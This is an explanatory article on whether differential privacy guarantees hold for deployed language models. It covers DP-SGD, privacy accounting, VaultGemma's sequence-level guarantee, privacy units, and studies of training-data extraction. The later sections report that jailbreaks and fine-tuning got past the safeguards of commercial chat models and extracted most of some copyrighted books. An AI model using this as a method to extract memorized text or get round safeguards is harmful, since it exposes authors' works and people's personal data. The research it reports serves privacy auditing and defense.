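# Do formal privacy guarantees hold for deployed large language models?

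## Differential privacy and how language models are trained with it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any single piece of data can change the result of a computation. It works by adding measured amounts of randomness to the computation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for databases such as hospital records, where an analyst wants averages but nobody should be able to work out one patient's record. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to neural networks, where the computation is a whole training run and the result is the trained model. Calling a language model "differentially private" is therefore a claim about its training procedure, stated with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and the unit of data they apply to. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) points out that DP deals with anonymity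 and not with other privacy questions, such as whether people consented to the use of their data.

Such a limit is needed because language models can memorize pieces of their training text and reproduce them. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) measured this by planting artificial secrets in training data and checking how strongly the trained model preferred them to similar strings it had never seen. In one experiment, a network far too small to store its 5 megabytes of financial news by rote still memorized a social security number from a single added sentence, and completed the number from its first few digits. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released. Of 1,800 candidate passages drawn from the model, more than 600 were verbatim training text, including one person's name,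 address and phone number. Some of this text came from only one document. In the 2018 experiments, the usual remedies for overfitting did not stop memorization. Only training with DP removed it, and this somewhat reduced the model's quality.

### The definition

Write M for the training procedure, D for a training dataset, and D′ for the same dataset with one unit of data added or removed. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set A of possible results,

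> P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

P stands for probability. The randomness comes only from the procedure, which draws random batches and adds random noise, while the data are fixed. Since D and D′ can be swapped, the bound applies in both directions, so adding a record cannot make any result much more or much less likely.

The set A is any property that a finished model might have. Suppose the property is completing "Call Maria at" with one particular phone number, and only one training sequence contains that number. If a run without that sequence would produce such a model once in a million times, then at ε = 2, where e^ε is about 7.4, a run with the sequence would do so at most about 7.4 times in a million. If thousands of other sequences also contain the number, a run without this one would probably produce the same completion anyway, so the bound does not protect Maria's number.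 *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of a language model trained with DP, similarly says that the model should respond as if it had never trained on a given sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

The additive term δ loosens the inequality slightly. With δ = 0, the inequality would have to hold for even the rarest results, which is impossible with the Gaussian noise used in private training. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain this with a worst case in which a procedure could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ, or δ·n records on average. Gaussian noise does not fail in that way. For any smaller positive δ, the bound still holds at some larger ε, so a single procedure has many valid (ε, δ) pairs, of which its developer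 reports one.

The formula does not specify how D and D′ differ, so the developer must choose a privacy unit and an adjacency rule. The unit may be a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words), a document, or everything that one person wrote. The rule determines whether that unit is added or removed, blanked out, or replaced with a different one. Two ε values are comparable only if both the unit and the rule match. For the same ε, a guarantee under replacement is roughly twice as strong as one under the other rules, according to Ponomareva and colleagues.

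### Composition, post-processing and groups

If two differentially private computations use the same data, releasing both results is still differentially private, but with a weaker bound. This rule is called composition, and in its simplest version the ε values add up and so do the δ values. Composition lets a designer derive a privacy guarantee for a training run of 100,000 steps from a guarantee for a single step. It also applies across models, so if a second model is trained on the same text, its ε is added to the first model's for anyone who can see both.

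The most important property of differential privacy after release is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does with the output of a differentially private algorithm can weaken the privacy bound, as long as they do not go back to the data. For a language model, the output in the proof is the complete set of weights, so the bound also covers every later query. A user can send billions of prompts, read the probability of every token and compare the answers with outside databases without changing ε. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* lists running a trained model among the ordinary examples of post-processing.

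If a hospital fine-tunes a differentially private model on its medical notes without differential privacy, the original guarantee still covers the original training data but not the notes. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used VaultGemma to study whether private pretraining changes how a model later responds to sensitive data in fine-tuning.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that DP training protects more than necessary, because it defends against an attacker who holds the weights, while a deployed language model exposes only its outputs. This objection has some force for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but little for VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

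The bound also weakens when it covers several units together. For k units, ε becomes k times as large and δ grows even faster, so a guarantee for one sequence may do little to protect a person who wrote hundreds.

### One step of private training

The basic way to make a computation private is to add noise in proportion to its sensitivity, which is the most that one unit of data can change the result. If every number in a sum lies between −1 and 1, adding or removing one changes the sum by at most 1, so noise of a comparable size makes it hard to tell whether any particular number was included. If the numbers could be arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

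Training has exactly that difficulty. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most affect the error on that example. An unusual example can have an enormous gradient. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered adding noise just once, to the finished weights, and rejected the idea. In general nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the weights over a whole run, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), puts the limit inside each step:

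1. **Sample a batch.** In the version that the standard proof covers, each example enters the batch independently with the same small probability q. This is Poisson sampling, and it makes the size of the batch vary a little from step to step.
2. **Compute the gradients.** The program works out a separate gradient g for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average, which is cheaper to obtain.
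3. **Clip.** It multiplies each gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed limit. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.8 passes through unchanged, and one of length 40 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1.
4. **Sum and add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, and then adds to every coordinate of the sum an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
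5. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by the intended batch size and uses the result to change the weights, either by plain gradient descent or with another optimizer such as Adam.

After clipping, one example can change the sum by at most C, whatever the example contains, so the algorithm itself sets the sensitivity. Post-processing covers the last item on the list because the optimizer uses only the noisy sum. Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they can do so after averaging, which does not limit each example's contribution.

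Privacy depends on σ, the noise relative to the largest contribution of one example, while learning depends on the noise that remains after dividing by the batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this second quantity the noise-batch ratio in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. Doubling the batch at the same σ halves the noise in the average gradient, but it also doubles each example's chance of selection, which loses some privacy. They trained BERT models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with many noise levels. For a given amount of computation, the best model under DP was typically at least ten times smaller than the best one without it, and it trained best with much larger batches. More computation sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the dataset or ε grew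 too.

DP-SGD is still the standard method ten years after its invention. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) calls it the state of the art and names Google and Meta among its users.

### From noise to epsilon

Privacy accounting calculates ε from the settings of a training run. The program that does this, called the accountant, takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q, the number of steps T and the chosen δ. Because it does not use the training text or the trained model, a developer can run it before training starts. Developers usually choose a target ε first and use the accountant to find the least noise that meets it.

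The central quantity is the privacy loss of a result o:

> loss(o) = log [ P(M(D) = o) / P(M(D′) = o) ]

A loss of zero means that the result is equally likely with and without the record, and a loss of 2 means that it is 7.4 times as likely with it. The loss is random because the result is random. An (ε, δ) guarantee roughly limits how often the loss exceeds ε. Simple composition adds up the worst-case loss of every step. But some steps give results that are more likely with the record and others give results that are more likely without it, so much of the loss cancels out. Abadi and colleagues made use of this by tracking the moments of the loss, which describe the shape of its distribution and add up from step to step, and converting the total into ε only at the end. With their method, ε grows in proportion to q√T instead of qT. Newer accountants, including the one Google used for VaultGemma,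 compute with the distribution of the loss directly.

The choice of accounting method can greatly change the ε reported for a training run. Abadi and colleagues gave the example of a run with 10,000 steps, a 1% sampling probability, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier theorem gives an ε of about 9.34, and their accountant gives about 1.26. The weights, and whatever they leak, are the same in both cases. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) noted that a model's privacy could therefore "improve" years after training, because theorists had tightened the proof. They also gave a reason to think that such improvements had ended for DP-SGD. Their most powerful simulated attacker already reached the proved bound, so any lower bound on ε would need extra assumptions about what real attackers can see or do.

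Much of the privacy in these calculations comes from random sampling. Few training steps use a given example, and someone who inspects the weights does not know which ones. When the ε of a single step is small, sampling each example with probability q multiplies that ε by roughly q.

### VaultGemma as a worked example

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, with public weights and a technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), by the VaultGemma Team. The team trained the model from scratch with DP-SGD, on the same text mixture that Google had used for its Gemma 2 models. In late 2026 researchers were still using it as their example of a language model with private pretraining. Its published settings, with three estimates derived from them, are these:

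| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1 billion |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens |
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Proved guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Number of sequences (estimate) | about 12.7 billion |
| Chance that a sequence enters a given batch (estimate) | about 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
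| Times that training uses a sequence (estimate) | about 4 |

The estimates assume that the 13 trillion tokens fill the sequences completely. At 1,024 tokens each, that makes 12.7 billion sequences. A batch of 517,989 is about one in 24,500 of those, so 100,000 batches use each sequence about four times on average. Because the selection is random, around one sequence in sixty would never be used.

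Google's chips need inputs of a fixed shape, which makes batches of varying size awkward. The team used a workaround from *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The program samples as before, fills any empty places with dummy examples that carry no weight, and drops any surplus examples. The technical report lists 2,048 chips, four examples at a time on each, and 64 rounds per update, which gives 524,288 places. A sampled batch would exceed that only if its size were almost nine standard deviations above average, so in practice the program should never need to drop examples. Sinha and McKenna write that the project began with simple uniform batches and switched to Poisson sampling to get the best guarantee for the least noise.

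VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is low on its own. One sequence can move the sum by as much as C, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.614 C, so an observer who knew which batch to check would have a fairly good chance of detecting the sequence. Chua and colleagues give an exact formula for batches taken in a fixed, known order. With VaultGemma's noise, four passes over the data and the same δ, it gives an ε of about 25 (again an estimate from the published settings). Random sampling lowers this to 2.0, but only if the training run actually sampled its batches that way.

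VaultGemma's δ is about 1/n, which is roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹ if n is the estimated 12.7 billion sequences. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n, though McKenna and colleagues describe a δ of about 1/n as a common choice in the literature. This seems a minor weakness because Gaussian noise does not expose whole records at random, but the setting is looser than it appears from such a small number.

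Training with DP made the model less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, scored 39.8. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 6.0. According to the team, private training now produces models about as useful as those that ordinary training produced five years earlier.

### Proved, true and measured leakage

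VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is a proved upper bound. The true ε is the smallest value for which the training procedure, as its developers ran it, satisfies the definition at the stated δ. Nobody can compute that value for a large network, but it may well be lower than 2.0, because the proof allows for an attacker who sees the weights after every step and can choose the gradients that enter the sum. The proof also has to hold for every dataset, even one built to be as revealing as possible.

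Experiments approach the true value from below. Membership inference is the attempt to decide, from a model's behaviour, whether a given example was in its training data, and the definition of DP limits every such attempt. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, write the limit as

> true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

where the true positive rate is the share of actual training examples that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other examples that it flags by mistake. An auditor can turn this around. If a test does better than some value of ε permits, the true ε must be larger than that value. The highest value that an auditor can rule out in this way is the audited ε.

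Nasr and colleagues made such measurements on small networks that they had trained to recognize handwritten digits, with a proved ε of 2. When the attacker had all the powers that the proof allows for, the measured leakage essentially reached the bound. Under realistic restrictions it was far lower, but that figure may not be the true one, because a weak test can also produce a low reading. They also found that an attacker who saw only the final model did almost as well as one who saw every intermediate version, so keeping the intermediate weights secret, as nearly every developer does, may protect less than one would expect. Extraction tests, which count the passages of training text that a model reproduces, also measure leakage, but their counts cannot be converted into an ε.

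The true ε lies between the audited value and the proved one if the proof is right and the code and reported settings match it. An audited ε clearly above the proved one is evidence of a mistake in the proof, the code or the description of the run.

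## Find out whether a model has a guarantee, and what leaks without one

A developer that has trained a model with DP can state an ε, a δ and a privacy unit, so readers can look for these three values. Phrases such as "privacy-preserving" or "filtered for personal information" don't show that a model has a formal guarantee. Very few language models have a stated ε, and those that do are either small or have a guarantee for only part of their training data.

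### Models with a guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee covers all of its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. *VaultGemma* described the model as the largest yet with public weights to be trained with a formal privacy guarantee. It has about one billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chat model.

Google has also used DP for the language models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites a paper on training these models by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update to a shared model and sends Google the update instead of the typed text. A guarantee applies to a particular training run and does not extend to the developer's other products, so Gboard's use of DP is not evidence that Gemini, Google's chat model, has a guarantee or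 lacks one.

A company can also take an existing model and fine-tune it with DP on its own records. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 conference talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, presents a way to do this for Google's Gemma models with JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma. The method is meant to protect the fine-tuning dataset from extraction, and its guarantee covers only that dataset. If a bank privately fine-tunes a model on customers' letters, the guarantee covers the letters but not a forum post by one of those customers in the pretraining data. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning does not erase what the model has already memorized.

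A model can also get a privacy guarantee through synthetic data. A hospital could train a text generator with DP on its patient records, have it write artificial records, and give only those to the developers of a second model. By the post-processing rule, the second model then has the same privacy bound for the real records as the generator. This works only if the generator was trained with DP, because otherwise it can reproduce passages it memorized, and the second model can learn them.

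### What the leading chat models offer instead

No stated ε is known for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading chat models of late 2026. The evidence is better for some than for others.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), synthetic text from three earlier GPT models and, depending on users' settings, ChatGPT conversations. The document lists deduplication, quality and safety filters, and filtering to reduce personal information. It does not mention differential privacy, and the optional field for other information about data processing contains only "N/A". The form covers data, not the training algorithm, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI trained the model without differential privacy.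 The document's account of the data also applies to later releases of the model, which presumably include GPT-6.2 Astra.

For Claude, the closest evidence concerns the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists deduplication and classification (automatic sorting of documents) among the methods for cleaning the training data, and its description of the training process does not mention DP. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, refers readers to a separate system card for the newer version.

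Gemini 4 probably has no guarantee, but this is only an inference. Google publicized VaultGemma's guarantee widely and would have little reason to keep quiet about one for its main model. Differential privacy also makes models less capable, so a guarantee is unlikely for all three. In the VaultGemma team's comparison, a privately trained model performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

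| Model | Stated DP guarantee | Data it covers |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | ε ≤ 2.0 | All pretraining text, by sequence |
| Gboard's keyboard models | Yes | Typing data used for training |
| Models fine-tuned with DP | Varies | Fine-tuning data only |
| Models trained on DP synthetic text | Varies | Records behind the synthetic text |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | None found | |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | None found | |
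| Gemini 4 | None found | |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 | None | |

Developers use several measures instead of a guarantee. Before training, they remove repeated documents and some personal information. After training, they teach the model to refuse certain requests, and add standing instructions (the system prompt) and filters that check its answers. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that the leading companies have told courts they rely on the measures added after training to keep their models from reproducing copyrighted text.

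### How researchers measure extraction

Without a proved bound, the only way to learn what a model leaks is to test it. Extraction tests differ in what they count as a match. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the differences using Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, and the passage in *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy".

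The most common measure is discoverable extraction. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and has it continue by always choosing the most likely next token. The text counts as extracted only if the output matches the other 50 (the suffix) exactly. The Gatsby passage doesn't count, because Llama reproduces Fitzgerald's words but ends with an ellipsis instead of a period.

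Always taking the most likely token is also unlike ordinary use, where a system picks at random among the likely ones and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Probabilistic extraction therefore asks how likely the model is to produce the exact suffix:

> p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The researcher can compute this by running the model once over the whole passage, without generating anything. For the Gatsby passage, p is 14.3%, so about one attempt in seven would produce the exact text. Discoverable extraction cannot show the difference between a passage that would take about two attempts (p = 50%) and one that would take about 500 (p = 0.2%).

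Researchers also have to choose how large p must be before a passage counts as extracted. A common threshold is 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. This is a demanding threshold because the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens multiply together. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the full suffix only 0.5% of the time. To reach 0.1%, the model must give the correct tokens a typical probability of about 87%, which it rarely does for text it has not memorized.

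Near-verbatim extraction also counts text that differs slightly from the original. The version with the ellipsis has a probability of 14.8%, and another version, two edits away from the original, has 6.7%. Adding the exact text brings the total to about 36%, two and a half times the probability of an exact match alone, and other close variants would raise it further. For personal data, this looser measure is often more relevant, because a medical note with a missing comma reveals as much as the original.

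### Two hundred books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models with public weights, none with a DP guarantee, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked half of the books at random, and the rest included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

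Earlier studies mostly sampled passages at random and reported an average. Cooper and colleagues instead moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability of extraction at every position. For *The Great Gatsby*, this produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that falls inside at least one extractable suffix.

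Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, coverage was about 91% even with the threshold raised to 1%, and 43% of the book lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, stayed below 0.4% on every model. An average rate is therefore of very little use for judging the risk to one particular document, whereas a DP bound applies to each unit separately.

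The team also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the whole *Harry Potter* book, not just short passages. Given only the first few words, the model generated the entire book almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The team describes this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

A model might in principle guess such text without having memorized it, so the researchers ran two kinds of control. They tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after training had ended. In one of these books, no passage other than the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even 10⁻¹³ percent, a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could extract only famous quotations, including lines from the King James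 Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very likely seen elsewhere.

With those controls, the positive results are hard to dispute, but the negative ones are weaker evidence because a longer prefix often extracts more text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A low score is therefore a lower bound on how much a model has memorized.

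How much a model memorizes also depends on how its developer trains it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4% and 6%. Among Llama models of similar size, the newer ones had usually memorized more, so a user cannot assume that a newer model leaks less.

### One book in four production models

The models in that study were base models, which simply continue a text and have no safeguards around them. Commercial chat systems add refusals and filters, and Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract thirteen books from four systems then on sale. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the order in which they appear in the book. These are their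 results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction, with or without a jailbreak. Extraction was also inexpensive, costing $2.44 for the run on Gemini and about $120 for the one on Claude.

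*Harry Potter* was among the worst cases. Most other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of four books, two of which were in the public domain. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events but none of the book's text, and the researchers rightly did not count these as extraction. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, and extracted nothing.

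The table is not a ranking of the models, because each figure comes from a single run, generally the most successful one, and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is particularly hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The refusal shows that a safeguard took effect, but the model may still have memorized the remaining chapters.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the percentages do not carry over to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may have memorized more or less and have different safeguards. The results show that a commercial system with refusals and filters can leak, but not that a current model does.

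### Why refusals and filters are not guarantees

Refusals and output filters change what a model produces but leave memorized text in its weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that courts have disagreed about whether this makes the model itself a copy. A German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while a British court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training photographs. For privacy, whether the model is legally a copy matters less than whether someone can extract the text.

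A model's safeguards can be separate from its weights. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If one has memorized a passage, so has the other. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters.

Further training, called fine-tuning, can also make a model reproduce text it memorized earlier. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

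Testing cannot guarantee that a filter will work on every prompt. It shows only that the filter stopped the prompts the testers tried, and users will try others. The DP bound does cover every prompt, because of the post-processing rule.

Deduplication and data filtering are different because they act before training and so change what the model memorizes. Cooper and colleagues count deduplication among the training choices that significantly affect memorization. It is well worth doing, but it sets no limit on the memorization that remains. Some of the text that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 appeared in only one document, which deduplication would have left in place. Filters for personal information also miss things. The VaultGemma team used them but still cites the sensitive information that can remain in large datasets as a reason for private pretraining.

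### What famous books can show about personal data

Unlike *Harry Potter*, most personal data does not appear on the internet in thousands of copies. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues extracted books from Llama 3 models and found that the success rate rose with a book's popularity, and so probably with the number of copies in the training data. The same pattern appears within books. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that many websites repeat.

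A private letter posted online is probably about as exposed as *Sandman Slim*, or less. The tests also assume that the person asking already has the text just before the target, which is easy to get for a published novel but much harder for someone else's letter. The high percentages for famous books therefore probably overstate the risk to a typical person. Some risk remains, since GPT-2 reproduced one person's contact details.

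Better evidence would come from models whose developers know exactly how often each personal detail appears in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues built models for this purpose in *HUBBLE*. They trained two versions of each model, one on ordinary English text and the other on the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions.

The famous books are also a poor guide to how much DP would have helped. At ε = 2 per sequence, the bound for 100 copies of a passage is ε = 200, which is too weak to limit memorization in practice. A privately trained model could therefore memorize a popular novel without breaking its guarantee.

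## Check whose data the guarantee covers

The same weakness affects ordinary personal data. An ε of 2 can protect a person well or hardly at all, depending on how much of that person's text is in one privacy unit.

Suppose a woman writes 200 posts about her illness on a support forum and gives her phone number in one of them. If the guarantee covers each post separately, ε = 2 limits what a model can reveal about the phone number. But the illness comes up in all 200 posts, and the bound for 200 posts together is ε = 400, which is no limit in practice. If the guarantee covers everything she wrote as a single unit, ε = 2 limits what the model can reveal about both the phone number and the illness.

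| Privacy unit | What the bound hides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One stretch of text of fixed length | The rest of the document, and repeats |
| Document | One email, post or article | The author's other documents, and forwarded copies |
| User | Everything from one account | What other people write about the user |

The unit can also be a single event, such as one transaction. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *event-level privacy* in its glossary. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), the unit is one prompt. The paper is unusually clear that its guarantee covers a prompt and not a person, so someone who contributes many prompts gets only the weaker bound for a group of prompts.

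Small privacy units also protect people unequally. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails by employees of the failed energy company. In the paper's version, the median sender had 2 records and the busiest had 5,049. A guarantee of ε = 1 per record would therefore give the median sender a bound of ε = 2 and the busiest a bound of ε = 5,049.

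### Why text has no natural records

If a table of hospital patients has one row per patient, deleting a row removes what the table holds about that person. DP then gives patients roughly the protection they would have had by withholding their data. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that this protection is much less useful for text, because people often can't keep a secret just by withholding their own words.

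In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the kids, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave two messages that reveal her secret. Treating the whole conversation as the unit of protection would cover Bob's question, but not his conversation with Charlie, in which Alice took no part.

They also found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to set up insurance. A user-level guarantee would still hide this number if it appeared only in that employee's emails. If the colleague forwarded the message, the number would be in two users' data. Chua and colleagues removed forwarded emails from their version of the corpus because these complicate the privacy accounting. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a company with a real archive would have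 to decide whose data a forwarded email counts as.

Brown and colleagues also object that the bound weakens as more people share a secret. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. For a model trained on their emails, the bound for the whole investigation would be about 300 times the ε for one journalist, even though sharing the secret among 300 people didn't make it less sensitive. Their ideal is "secret-level" privacy, where adding or removing every reference to a secret makes little difference to the model. But then someone would have to work out where each secret begins and ends, and one attraction of DP is that it avoids that task.

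"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" recommends training language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. It accepts that training with differential privacy is better for users than training without it, and that the guarantee works as people expect for data such as a search history, which usually stays with one person.

### The reply from user-level training

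Researchers who work on user-level DP mostly accept these examples but draw a milder conclusion. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) concede in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, that true person-level privacy would need a dataset with perfect labels for every person connected with every example. Such labels essentially never exist, since some people have two accounts and others share one.

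They answer that the bound weakens gradually. If ε = 1 per account, someone with two accounts still has a bound of ε = 2. If five members of a family discuss one member's medical condition, the bound for that fact is five times the bound for one user. For emails and chats, the survey recommends attributing each message to everyone who sent or received it, and then capping the number of training messages attributed to each user. Bob's question about custody would then count as Alice's data as well as his own, but his message to Charlie still wouldn't count as Alice's.

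This works for secrets that few people share. If five relatives share a secret and each has ε = 1, their combined ε is 5. Their data can then make an output at most about 148 times more likely, which still gives some protection if the output was very unlikely to begin with. Three hundred journalists who share a secret would have a combined ε of 300, which gives no useful protection. So Brown and colleagues seem right that DP cannot promise to keep a widely shared secret. But their claim that the promise "loses most of its meaning" for language data seems too strong for chat logs or search queries, where most secrets probably stay within a few accounts.

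Their objection is harder to answer for web text. User-level training needs a list of users, which a web crawl does not provide. Generally, nobody can say who wrote each page, let alone whom it is about. This is presumably why Google chose a much smaller unit for VaultGemma.

### VaultGemma's unit

*VaultGemma* states in its introduction that private pretraining lets a model learn without depending too much on "any single document or user's data". Its formal guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, "after sampling and packing".

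The team first sampled documents from many source datasets, weighting the datasets differently because their quality varies. As a result, the training mixture can contain the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the number is below three. The team then packed the documents into sequences of equal length, so several short documents may share one sequence, and a long document may run across many. The privacy guarantee applies only to these sequences. If two sequences are identical because the team drew a document twice, they count as separate units.

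The guarantee more than covers a short comment that shares its sequence with other comments, because it protects the whole sequence. But if the team drew a document seven times, each protected sequence holds at most a seventh of that document's presence in the training data. Training also uses each sequence roughly four times. The privacy accounting allows for that reuse, but it treats each extra copy of a document as unrelated text.

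The adjacency rule is "zeroing-out", which compares the real dataset with one where a single sequence is blank and all the others are unchanged. This is not quite the same as if Google had never collected the document, because packing might then have divided the text after it differently and so changed many other sequences.

### The arithmetic for seven copies

Suppose that a secret appears in one short document, and that each of its seven copies falls inside a single sequence. Let D₀ be the dataset with all seven copies, D₁ the dataset with one of them blanked out, and so on to D₇, where none is left. Each dataset differs from the next by one unit, so the definition of DP applies at every step. After two steps it gives

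> P(M(D₀) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₁) ∈ A) + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P(M(D₂) ∈ A) + e^ε · δ + δ

and after k steps

> P(M(D₀) ∈ A) ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(Dₖ) ∈ A) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The new ε is therefore kε, and the new δ is the last term. With VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the results are as follows:

| Copies (k) | ε | Factor e^(kε) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
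| 3 | 6 | 403 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | above 1 |

A model trained without the phone number would complete it once in a million training runs. With one copy in the data, the guarantee limits the probability of completing it to about 7.4 in a million. With seven copies (k = 7), ε is at most 14, and the guarantee no longer limits the probability. From 13 copies on, δ is above 1, so any training procedure satisfies the inequality, private or not.

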